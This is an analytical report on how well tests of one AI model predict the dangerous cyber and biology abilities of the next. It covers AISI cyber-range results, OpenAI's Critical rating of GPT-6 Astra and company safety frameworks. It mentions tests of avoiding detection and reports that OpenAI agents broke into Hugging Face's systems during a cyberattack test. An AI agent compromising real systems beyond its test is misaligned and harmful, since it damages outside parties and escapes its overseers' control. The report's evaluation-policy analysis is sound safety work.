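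Much of this evidence comes from closely connected organizations. SecureBio designed the VCT, contributed researchers to the novice study and the reanalysis, and published the reply by Jia and colleagues. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, helped fund the laboratory trial. These connections don't make the findings wrong, and few other groups have the expertise to do this work, but independent replications would be especially valuable.

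The trial partly supports Jia and colleagues. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow human cells within eight weeks, many more than the researchers had expected for a skill that people usually learn from a mentor. Far fewer assembled DNA or produced the virus, and for the DNA task at least, many of the participants with models failed because of a bad plan. A better model could help most with planning, although *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) found that models were still weaker at choosing the approach an expert would consider best than at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence.

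## Cyberattack tests of successive models in 2026

A model can attempt a whole cyberattack by itself on a simulated network, so the cybersecurity evidence is more direct than the evidence from biology. Testers don't have to recruit novices or wait eight weeks, and they can repeat the attack many times with each new model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has built several of these simulated networks, called cyber ranges. Early in 2026, the best model got about halfway through an attack on a weakly defended network. By December, AISI had seen two models break into a much better protected network in every run they completed.

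### Steps and completed attacks

AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 computers. An attacker needs 32 steps to get from a first look around the network to full control of it, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, also from AISI, explains that the range is an easier target than many real networks because the model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms.

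Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, completed an average of 16 steps over ten runs and never finished the attack. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish the attack, doing so in three of ten runs. Between the two models, the average number of steps rose by a little over a third, while completed attacks in the same runs went from none to three.

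A simple calculation shows how the two measures are related. Suppose a model has the same chance, q, of getting through each step, and a run ends at the first failure. Then

average steps = q + q² + … + q³²

completion rate = q³²

| Chance of passing each step | Average steps out of 32 | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.7 | 3% |
| 0.953 | 16 | 21% |
| 0.976 | 22 | 46% |
| 0.99 | 27 | 72% |

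Under these assumptions, a small improvement at each step raises the average from 16 steps to 22 and more than doubles the completion rate. A model averaging 16 steps would finish about one run in five and would fail all ten runs only about 9% of the time, so Opus 4.6 was either somewhat unlucky or faced some steps that were much harder than others.

Mythos Preview's results also suggest that the steps were not equally hard. Its three finished runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed, so the other seven runs averaged about 18 steps, only two more than Opus 4.6. Most of the gain in the average therefore came from the finished runs. This would happen if there were a difficult stretch somewhere past the halfway point and Mythos Preview usually went on to finish once it got through. In that case, the average number of steps would rise more smoothly than the underlying ability.

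Ten runs are too few to conclude much more. Even if the two models had been equally likely to finish, Mythos Preview would have had all three completions about one time in ten. Later results make luck an unlikely explanation. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished six runs out of ten, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished three.

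Opus 4.6's partial progress was a useful warning because it showed that models could already do about half of the attack before any had completed it. But it did not show how soon a model would finish. One did so two months later, though a tester who suspected one very hard step could reasonably have expected a much longer wait.

### The effect of the token budget

AISI stopped each run after 100 million tokens, and that limit affected the results. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the limit, and AISI expects that it would have done better with more. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the research behind the ranges, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Their performance rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the compute they used while working on the attack, and the researchers saw no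 sign of it leveling off. In terms of tokens, this relation is approximately

steps ≈ a + b × log₁₀(tokens)

where a and b differ between models. Each tenfold increase in the budget adds b steps. With an invented value of b = 6, a model that averages 16 steps on 100 million tokens would average 10 on 10 million and 22 on a billion. The weaker model would then get as far as the stronger one if it had ten times the budget. This assumes that the line continues beyond the budgets that AISI tried, and it must flatten eventually, since the attack has only 32 steps.

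AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6. An attacker could afford to use ten times as many tokens, which would cost about $850. A small model's failure within a fixed budget may therefore mean only that the attack would have cost more than the testers spent.

AISI and Irregular, a company that tests models' cyberattack abilities, concluded in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that testers need large token budgets to understand recent models. Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. A tester who bases the budget on what helps an old or weak model could therefore set it too low for the next one and underestimate the gap between the two.

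### Where a model gets stuck

Another range, Cooling Tower, tests a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview could not complete it. The model got stuck in the sections that involve ordinary office computing, so AISI warned that the failure did not necessarily mean it was bad at attacking industrial systems.

The newer version of the same model then completed Cooling Tower in three of ten runs. AISI calls this version a newer checkpoint, which normally means a copy saved later in training, and notes that large gains "do not always require new model releases". A developer who tested the first version and then waited for a larger model before testing again would have missed the improvement.

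AISI's comparison of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, also shows that models with equal scores on short tasks can differ considerably in how far they get through a long attack. On 70 separate tasks, each testing a particular cyber skill, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6. On The Last Ones, it matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled, and overall it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the separate tasks but did worse than the less capable Sonnet 4.5 on the range. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence, though, because it has far fewer ranges than tasks.

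It also cautions that knowing where a model stalled isn't enough to tell whether it lacked the cyber skill for that step or the ability to keep a long plan going. The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If the model lacked a particular skill, a larger model with similar training might stall in the same place. If it lost track of its plan, any general improvement in long tasks could carry the next model past that point, even if its developer did not improve its knowledge of cybersecurity.

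### From eight months to less than five

AISI also tracks progress by estimating each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that the model can complete with a given reliability. For example, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

If the time horizon doubles every T months, then after t months

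new horizon = old horizon × 2^(t/T)

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon's doubling time, T, was eight months, or growth of about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI could not say whether their results were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

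Going from a 16-minute horizon to an eight-hour one takes about five doublings, or 39 months at the first rate and 23 at the second. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more, on every attempt, a little over six months after Sonnet 4.5 came out. This comparison exaggerates the speed somewhat, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model of its time at cyberattacks, and succeeding at six particular tasks is not the same as having an eight-hour horizon. But even with generous allowances for both, a forecaster would have expected a longer wait.

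The estimates are uncertain because AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks, relying on experts' guesses for the rest, and because each trend includes few models. However, leaving out any one model changes the 4.7-month figure only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's results for software tasks imply a similar rate, with the horizon doubling about every 4.2 months since late 2024.

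The test is also too easy to measure the newest models precisely. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so a model that completes nearly every task could have a horizon of 12 hours or 50. Strong models therefore bunch together at the top of the scale, the reverse of the floor effect. AISI keeps the limit of 2.5 million tokens because without it success rates would be too high to calculate a horizon. The limit makes old and new models comparable, but it probably also makes progress look slower than it has been, because newer models benefit more from extra tokens.

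A trend across several companies' best models is a better basis for a forecast than one model's failure. But this trend went out of date within months, and AISI does not claim that it can be used to predict when a model will reach a particular capability threshold.

### Zero Energy

AISI next built Zero Energy, a range intended to stay difficult for longer. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and took five months to design, build and secure. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI planted a route through The Last Ones for models to find. Zero Energy has stronger security and no planted route, so a model has to find a way in that the designers did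 not intend.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, covers three OpenAI models.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A fault in AISI's computing systems cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, so its true success rate under these conditions is very likely above 75%. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI also saw both Astra models treat the network as a research problem, testing hypotheses about it and making their own tools where existing ones did not work. It had not seen this in its ranges before.

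The conditions were more favorable than those a real attacker would face. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results do not apply to the versions available to the public. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes other limits of the tests. The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching it or responding. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. This left fewer ways in, though it gave the models less to search through.

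AISI also misconfigured the range, giving the models more initial access to internal systems than it had intended. The models had no login credentials, but they effectively started like an attacker who already has a foothold. The runs are therefore weak evidence of whether a model could break in from outside. In the next version, AISI plans to test breaking in separately from what a model can do once it is inside.

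The mistake, the missing security team and the disabled safeguards all weaken the claim that the Astra models could do this to a real company more than they weaken the comparison with Sol. If the mistake also gave Sol a head start, as Thesis9's account implies, Sol failed even with that extra help.

The change from no successes to success in every run is as sharp as any in the published tests of dangerous abilities. But Zero Energy counts only completed attacks, and a limit on time or tokens may have made the change look sharper. AISI acknowledges that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Between the two Astra models, the median time fell by a factor of 2.8 and the median cost by a factor of 2.6. If Sol were as far behind GPT-6 Astra as GPT-6 Astra is behind its successor, a typical success would take it about 118 hours and cost $1,100. Nobody has shown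 that Sol could succeed at all, but a model that slow could easily fail every run that stopped sooner than that.

The completion rate also doesn't show the progress between the Astra models, because neither failed a completed run. Time and cost are more informative here, just as steps were on The Last Ones.

### What Sol had already shown

Sol's failure on Zero Energy could hardly have served as a warning, because models solved the range the first time AISI used it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". Partial progress would also be harder to score on this range than on The Last Ones, because it has no planted route and therefore no fixed list of steps to check off.

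Other tests of Sol came before Astra. In July, OpenAI tested Sol for Critical abilities, and it did not complete an attack. Irregular tested it on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that use current, widely available software and devices. As in Zero Energy, no one planted flaws for the model to find. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Sol solved 19 of the 197 FrontierCyber challenges. Sol also solved 7 of 11 long scenarios at least once, and all 22 of Irregular's medium and hard tests of single tasks.

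Sol had discovered previously unknown flaws in real database software and mobile phones, so it already had many of the skills that a complete attack requires. Irregular also found that Sol was weak against hardened targets, had trouble staying coherent over long tasks and was unreliable at carrying out many kinds of operation from start to finish. A developer could have inferred from these results that better planning alone might let Sol combine its separate skills into complete attacks.

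A forecaster extrapolating from GPT-5.5 and Sol would have expected the next model to improve very little. Irregular judged Sol only slightly stronger than GPT-5.5, which had already found the most severe of the flaws that Sol found. On the single tasks, the two models' average scores were within 2 percentage points of each other in all three areas. A successful FrontierCyber run cost about the same or slightly more with Sol.

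### Sol and Astra on the same challenges

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares Sol and GPT-6 Astra on the same 226 FrontierCyber challenges. Sol solved 34 and Astra solved 86. The table also gives average success rates for the long scenarios and the single tasks.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
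| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| Long scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Single tasks, attacking networks | 94% | 100% |
| Single tasks, finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Single tasks, avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |

Sol scored almost the same on the easy, medium and hard challenges, but Astra improved on them by different amounts. Astra's odds of success were more than ten times Sol's on the easy challenges, about two and a half times on the medium ones and about three times on the hard ones. Nobody could have predicted from Sol's scores alone which group would improve most. The difficulty labels are also imperfect, because Irregular assigns them partly by prediction, and both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones.

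Both models scored zero on the elite challenges, even though Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges overall. Because of this floor effect, Astra's score does not show how close it is to solving one.

Astra's average on the long scenarios was more than double Sol's, which is consistent with Sol having skills it could not yet combine. Astra succeeded at least once on nine of the ten scenarios. The single tasks would have given a developer less warning of the change, since Sol was already close to the maximum in two areas. Counting only whether a model ever solved each task could even have made Astra look less capable, because it solved 20 of the 22 single tasks at least once, while Sol had solved all 22 in Irregular's earlier test.

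Astra was hardly better than Sol at avoiding detection. This limits what the Zero Energy result implies about real companies, because a model could succeed in that test without avoiding detection. A developer who measured cyber ability by detection avoidance would also have missed the very large improvement from Sol to Astra on the easy FrontierCyber challenges.

Sol's results also varied between the two reports. It solved just under 10% of the first set of FrontierCyber challenges and 15% of the second, but its averages on the single tasks were 4 to 6 points lower in the second report. Changes in the challenges, changes in how Irregular ran them, or luck could explain the differences. Comparing Astra's new FrontierCyber score with Sol's old one would have made the improvement from Sol to Astra look larger than it was.

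### OpenAI's rating of Astra

OpenAI recognized the step within a month of releasing Sol. The company's framework treats a model as Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of all levels of severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and turn them into working attacks. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

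OpenAI published Sol's High rating on 9 July. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra was Critical. It had reached that conclusion the night before, from expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating, the first OpenAI had given.

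OpenAI changed its wording because it had new evidence. In August it could no longer rule out the danger, much as with biology a year earlier, but by September it had positive evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and did much better than Sol on OpenAI's test with recent vulnerabilities. In expert-led tests, it also built complete attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system from previously unknown flaws. In July, Sol had found promising flaws but had not built complete attacks from them.

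Irregular was more cautious, concluding that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Irregular and OpenAI tested different systems and may define "hardened" differently. One of Irregular's browser tests, for example, had a major protection switched off, so Astra would have needed a further step to attack an ordinary browser. OpenAI's experts saw it complete that kind of step. The disagreement matters because OpenAI's definition of Critical depends on what counts as hardened.

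AISI later sided with OpenAI. It thinks the Zero Energy results support the Critical rating, particularly the condition about attacking a hardened target when given only a general goal. The head start and the absence of defenders make the results weaker evidence than the perfect record suggests, but OpenAI had made its decision three months earlier, based on other evidence.

In August, OpenAI also announced changes to how it handled Astra internally. It tightened protection of the model's parameters, restricted the networks and tools that Astra could reach, and began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, including during training and testing. It paused internal activities that did not yet meet the new requirements. Some work with Astra had evidently been going on under weaker controls, so OpenAI learned of the danger from Astra itself, after people inside the company had started using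 it.

OpenAI separately paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks to make its own systems more secure. During a test of cyberattack ability, its agents had broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August. Astra took no part in the incident, so the agents had compromised a real company while running on models that OpenAI had not rated Critical.

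OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 56 days after publishing Sol's rating. By then, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it was also encrypting saved copies of the model and requiring Astra-class models to pass a behavior check before staff could use them. It initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers. For the first 29 of those 56 days, the most recent public evidence about the cyber abilities of OpenAI's models came from a model that could not complete an attack of the Critical kind.

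## Rules for judging the next model by the last one

OpenAI learned how dangerous Astra was by testing Astra itself. Companies publish safety policies partly to learn of such dangers earlier. The policies set out when a company must test a model, when a simpler check will do, and when it can rely on results from a model it has already tested. METR compared these policies and found nine that covered how often to test, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Each of these rules relies on a guess, usually unstated, about how much a model's abilities can improve before the next test.

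### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind calls its main capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels, or CCLs. (They are not equivalent to OpenAI's Critical rating.) For each one it also sets a lower mark, the alert threshold, using test results, expert assessments and other information. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes alert thresholds as "designed to flag when a CCL may be reached before" the next full assessment. The distance between the two marks is a safety buffer, and it is wide enough only if

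alert threshold + largest rise before the next full assessment < critical level

In cybersecurity, Gemini 2.5 reached the alert threshold but not the critical level. Under the 2026 rules, Google DeepMind responds to such a result by assessing how close the model is to the critical level and preparing a response plan, which will usually involve stronger safeguards. But if the company judges that the risks are acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, it may instead move the alert threshold. That is reasonable when a test turns out to be too easy, but it also means that a higher threshold can be the only change that follows an alert.

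One model scoring between the alert threshold and the danger threshold does not show that the next one will. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. If a company had set the alert threshold at 50% on that exercise and the danger threshold at 70%, GPT-5 would have scored well below both, and the newer model would have exceeded both three months later. Part of the rise may come from comparing a general model with one specialized for programming, but a company that relied on the gap between the thresholds would still have had no warning.

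OpenAI drew a similar lesson from those scores. It told Axios that it was now "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach" its High level in cybersecurity, which in effect means it no longer relies on a buffer.

Alert thresholds have worked better in biology, where scores on the Virology Capabilities Test rose gradually from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra. A company testing every few months would have seen several results on the way up. Even there, a correct alarm gave little advance notice, since OpenAI was treating a model as High within about a month of warning about o3's successors.

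Google DeepMind also fully assesses every new frontier model before its first external release, so a model that crossed the whole buffer in one step would still be assessed before the public could use it. But the company would lose the time it had hoped to have to prepare safeguards, and its staff might already be using the model, as OpenAI's staff were with Astra.

The original plan put more weight on timing. When it introduced the framework, Google DeepMind (2024) said it would run its early warning tests "frequently enough that we have notice before that threshold is reached". In the 2026 version, the company says only that it "may" test more often, or adjust its alert thresholds, if progress is too fast for the buffer. It also added a lower set of thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and for risks from AI research and misalignment,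 but not for cybersecurity, where the largest recent jump occurred.

Esvelt proposes that threat-aware experts question each new model. This is the same type of alarm, with Stage 2 as the alert and Stage 3 as the danger line. It has the same weakness, because nobody knows how long models stay at Stage 2.

### Lighter checks for later versions

Google DeepMind repeats the full assessment for a later version of a model only if that version has meaningful new capabilities or clearly better performance, and the company also believes the improvement could undermine its earlier case that the risks were acceptable. To decide, it looks at the new version's origin and size, the kinds of data it handles, and its scores on general tests. It may also run shortened versions of its hazard tests. It can use the same process to decide whether models behind the frontier need a full assessment.

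This works if dangerous improvements show up in those general signs. AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview give reason to doubt that they do. A newer version of the model completed an attack on an industrial control system that the first version could not complete. The two versions had the same origin and probably the same size, so only test scores could have revealed the improvement. A shortened hazard test would be much more useful here than a general one, but the framework makes it optional.

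### Microsoft's leading indicators

Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Microsoft first screens its models for general abilities that a dangerous ability would require, such as scientific reasoning, planning and tool use, or advanced software engineering. It calls these tests "leading indicators". Any model that shows frontier-level ability on them goes on to a deeper assessment, in which testers try to elicit its full abilities in hazardous domains. Other models fall under the company's ordinary AI rules.

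Microsoft runs the screening tests during and after the main training run, after later training and before release, and then at least every six months. It uses only tests on which the best models typically score below 70%. This is sensible, because a test can't measure a strong model's improvement if most strong models already get nearly perfect scores.

The screen works only if dangerous abilities don't get ahead of general ones. Results on ordinary tests broadly support this, since Pimpale and colleagues predicted agents' scores fairly well from a single measure of general ability.

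A model's hazardous skills may not match its general ability. A screen based on long professional tasks would have ranked GPT-5.6 Luna above GPT-5.5 and so overestimated Luna's ability to carry out attacks, which is a harmless mistake. The opposite error would be dangerous, because a model with ordinary general scores but unusual skill at attacks would never get the deeper assessment.

Extra training on a narrow subject is the most obvious way to create such a model. Microsoft screens a fine-tuned model if the fine-tuning used more than a third as much compute as the original training. For outside models whose training compute is unknown, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ operations. By fine-tuning on only hundreds or thousands of examples, which took a tiny fraction of the original compute, Snell and colleagues moved the point at which scores begin to rise. The one-third limit is therefore too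 high to catch a model that Microsoft has taught a single specialty, although it will catch one that Microsoft has largely rebuilt.

Microsoft has a partial remedy for models that have already had a deeper assessment. It will repeat the assessment after significant fine-tuning that might affect a hazardous ability, regardless of the compute used. Models that passed the first screen have had no deeper assessment to repeat, so the rule covers weaker models less well than stronger ones.

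Microsoft accepts that the screen is indirect, but argues that general tests are currently the most useful early sign of dangerous abilities. It intends to replace them with more direct tests as those improve.

### METR's pre-hazard thresholds

METR has drafted a policy for developers whose models are well behind the best. Under METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a model can skip the fuller tests if it meets three conditions:

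- It scores below a set level on every one of several general tests.
- It scores below a "pre-hazard threshold" on every one of several cheap tests related to biology, cyberattacks and AI research.
- Its developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

Failing any one of these brings in the fuller tests. The last condition covers the specialist models that a general screen would miss.

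METR leaves each developer to set the thresholds, but recommends setting them well below the scores of both human experts and the leading models of early 2024. It lists reference scores to help. The table shows some of these beside scores for Amazon's two Nova models, though Krishna and colleagues measured the Nova scores for other purposes.

| Test | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | GPT-4o | Best reference model | Human experts |
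|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, multiple choice | 34% | 48% | 57.4% | 73.1% (o1-preview) | 79% |
| BioLP-bench | 10% | 23% | 20% | 33% (o1) | 38.4% |

If Amazon had used this template with thresholds of, say, 40% and 15%, Nova Pro would have been exempt on these two tests and Nova Premier would have exceeded both thresholds. The comparison is rough because the reference scores on ProtocolQA use the most common of 32 answers. Still, it shows that the choice of test matters more than the exact threshold. On WMDP, where the two Nova models scored almost the same, no threshold could have separated them reliably.

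The template also avoids the floor effect if the developer chooses suitable tests. It triggers a warning at a modest score on a fairly easy task, so the developer doesn't have to wait for a first success on a hard one. A pre-hazard threshold on ExploitBench, for example, could have flagged GPT-6 Luna even though it completed none of the attacks on recent vulnerabilities.

A threshold tied to the models of early 2024 will exempt fewer models each year, since cheap models keep catching up with older flagship models. This is good for safety unless a developer responds by raising the threshold to keep its models exempt, without new evidence that the higher scores are safe.

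METR also asks developers to forecast how much more training compute their models would need to cross these thresholds. Weak models may be best suited to this forecast, because their scores on easier tests are still rising and can form a trend. The main obstacle is that a small developer may not have trained enough comparable models. Ruan and colleagues usually needed at least five models in a family to forecast a score directly from compute.

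### Retesting after a set growth in compute

A developer can also decide when to test based on how much it has scaled up. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the first version of its policy, called for new tests whenever there was a ">2x effective compute increase or major algorithmic breakthrough". Effective compute counts a better training method as if it were extra compute. A developer that uses three times as much compute with a method three times as efficient has increased its effective compute ninefold. METR's template is less strict. Once a model has exceeded one of the early thresholds, the developer repeats the full tests at every fourfold increase.

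The formula that Ruan and colleagues fitted to two harmless tasks gives a rough idea of how much a model could improve over such an interval. The table starts with a model that gets 1% of answers right and shows the score after each increase in training compute.

| Increase in compute | Unscrambling words | Subtracting three-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2% | 5% |
| 4 times | 3% | 22% |
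| 10 times | 7% | 71% |

On the unscrambling task, either rule would give plenty of notice. On subtraction, a developer who tested at every fourfold increase would see scores of 1%, 22% and then 88%. Testing at every doubling would show 1%, 5%, 22%, 59% and 88%. Snell and colleagues, using fine-tuning, could also forecast about four times ahead in their best case. An interval of two to four times is therefore defensible for tasks like these, but nobody has measured how steep the curve is for a dangerous ability.

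Training compute also leaves out much of what now makes models better. AISI found that models got further through a simulated attack as they used more tokens, with no new training. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has no compute multiple in its rules on which models to test. OpenAI writes there that advances in reasoning can bring out new abilities "without as much training as the previous paradigm". It gives this as a reason for using quick automated tests on its more frequent releases, but it is also a reason to distrust a trigger based on training compute.

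The 2025 version instead covers any release with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed. This includes every frontier model it plans to release externally, and any agent used only inside the company that is substantially more capable than earlier ones. During development, OpenAI selects a version to test if its forecasts suggest the model could pose a severe risk before release.

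This rule is more flexible than a fixed multiple, but someone has to judge what is plausible before seeing the results. Forecasts based on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would have implied only a small improvement in the next model's cyber abilities. The rule covered Astra because it was a frontier model meant for release, but it did not ensure that OpenAI tested Astra early enough.

### Forecasts in place of tests

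In its first policy, OpenAI used an imaginary case to show how it expected early warning to work. Its safety team discovers a better way of prompting models, updates its forecasts and concludes that a model still in training will reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months. The company then stops training the model until it has suitable safeguards. By contrast, OpenAI based its August 2026 warning about Astra on tests and expert assessments of the model itself.

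OpenAI was also too optimistic in expecting to have time to write its rules for Critical models before it had one. The 2025 version of its policy required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the policy "before reaching such a level with any model". According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the rewrite was still under way on 18 August, eleven days after OpenAI's announcement about Astra. Two weeks later, OpenAI rated Astra Critical under the existing framework.

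METR's template has a stronger forecasting requirement than any company rule described here. Before training a more powerful model, the developer must write a safety case, a structured argument that the next increase in scale will not cross a dangerous threshold unless the matching safeguards are in place. An outside organization must approve the safety case. The evidence can include test results, trends with scale and records of what the current model did during tests.

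In effect, this makes the developer prove that the last model is a good guide to the next one. Sol's results show how hard that would be, since a developer could have cited them as evidence that one more step was safe, while a skeptical reviewer could have read them as a warning. The template's main advantage is that it would have made them argue this before training rather than after, though the reviewer might still have lost the argument.

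METR sets a demanding standard for evidence based on failure. A failure counts only if a model that can't do the task very likely lacks the dangerous ability, and if the model still fails after serious efforts to make it succeed, including fine-tuning and better tools. Neither Esvelt's single conversation with Haiku nor a failure in a cyber range under a small token budget would meet that standard.

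### Retesting by the calendar

METR's template and Microsoft's policy both require tests at least every six months, even if the developer has not trained a larger model. METR's stated reason is "improved post-training enhancements", meaning better prompts, tools and extra training that raise an existing model's abilities.

The right interval between tests depends on how quickly abilities grow. AISI first estimated that the time horizon in cybersecurity doubles every eight months, which means it grows about 1.7-fold between six-monthly tests. AISI's later estimate, a doubling every 4.7 months, raises that to about 2.4-fold. A company that had been comfortable with 1.7-fold growth between tests would now need to test every three and a half months. AISI's estimates follow the best models of several companies, so a single model that nobody retrains would presumably improve more slowly.

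A six-month limit is certainly too long to cover a change of model. In just over four months of 2026, OpenAI went from rating its flagship High in cybersecurity to rating a cheaper tier Critical. OpenAI tested each new model at release, so no policy relied on the six-month limit to catch the change. The limit is a backstop for models already in use.

Anthropic now uses fixed time intervals mainly to schedule reports. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, promises a Risk Report every three to six months on all its publicly available models and some internal ones. The policy's timing rules don't mention compute. They require an extra analysis when Anthropic releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already publicly analyzed. For certain risks from internal models, the analysis is due within 30 days of Anthropic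 recognizing that a model goes significantly beyond earlier ones.

If a new model does not count as significantly more capable, Anthropic can leave it for the next regular report. Each report covers models available on a date up to 30 days before publication, so a model released just after that date could go uncovered for about seven months. Anthropic also publishes system cards with new releases, describing each model's tests and safeguards, so the delay affects the overall judgment about risk more than the test results.

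If "significantly more capable" is the trigger, Anthropic has to recognize a significant improvement before it has done the analysis. That should be easy with a change as large as the one from Sol to Astra. It would be harder with a model that had improved only at one kind of biological reasoning, because an average over general tests could hide the gain.

The consequences of crossing a threshold have also changed. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. The current version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. The company worries that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful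 ones will set the pace. Whether or not that argument is right, the change makes an early warning less useful because the response to it is less certain.

### Distilled and "similarly safe" models

Some rules exempt a model because of its relation to another one. In a footnote to its 2025 policy, OpenAI writes that a model distilled, fine-tuned or compressed from one that did not reach High will "ordinarily not require additional safety measures". This does not apply if OpenAI has reason to believe that the model's ability has increased significantly.

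This assumption is usually safe for distillation and compression, since the smaller model learns from the larger one or is a reduced copy of it. OpenAI reasoned similarly about Terra and Luna in July 2026. The assumption is less safe for fine-tuning, which Snell and colleagues found could help models begin to succeed at a task they would otherwise fail. OpenAI's footnote treats fine-tuning the same as distillation and compression, and relies on staff to notice exceptions.

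The exemption also matters less than it did when OpenAI wrote it. The footnote exempts a distilled model only if the original model was below High, and OpenAI treated the whole GPT-5.6 family as High in both cybersecurity and biology. Models distilled from that family therefore don't qualify, however small they are.

European rules use a similar idea. OpenAI has a separate policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for meeting its legal obligations, including those under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In it, OpenAI commits to deciding every six months whether to update its risk report on its most capable models. It will not consider an update necessary if a model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under an appendix to the code, if the model's abilities have not materially changed since the last update, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month.

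An exemption of this kind is sound when the comparison includes the relevant hazardous ability. An exemption based only on general tests would be risky, for the same reason as Microsoft's screen. Even a good comparison can go out of date. The weaker model may stay the same, but if a new technique helps it more than the model it was compared with, the two may no longer be similarly safe. OpenAI allows for this by treating each round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it can run lighter tests when it has reason to think a model's risks have changed.

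### Should weaker models be exempt?

The main argument for exempting weaker models is that full testing uses scarce people and time. No company could repeat the laboratory trial with novices for every cheap model it releases. Microsoft says it builds and uses a wide range of models, many designed for speed and efficiency rather than advanced abilities. Experts who spend a week confirming that one of these can't design a weapon lose that week for testing a model that might. Anthropic similarly recommends that governments try to spare smaller developers unnecessary compliance work.

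The argument is persuasive for laboratory trials and long expert interviews, but much less so for automated tests. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve runs on AISI's hardest cyber range cost roughly $2,000 in total. Building such a range takes months, but testing another model on it costs little more. A company that already has automated hazard tests saves very little by not running them on its smaller models.

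Exempting models from full testing also limits the evidence a company collects. If it fully tests only the models that its screen flags, it never finds out how often the screen misses a dangerous one. It could check by fully testing a few exempt models chosen at random. Routine tests of small models would also supply the lower points on a trend, which are needed to tell whether the flagship's score is a sudden jump or part of a steady rise.

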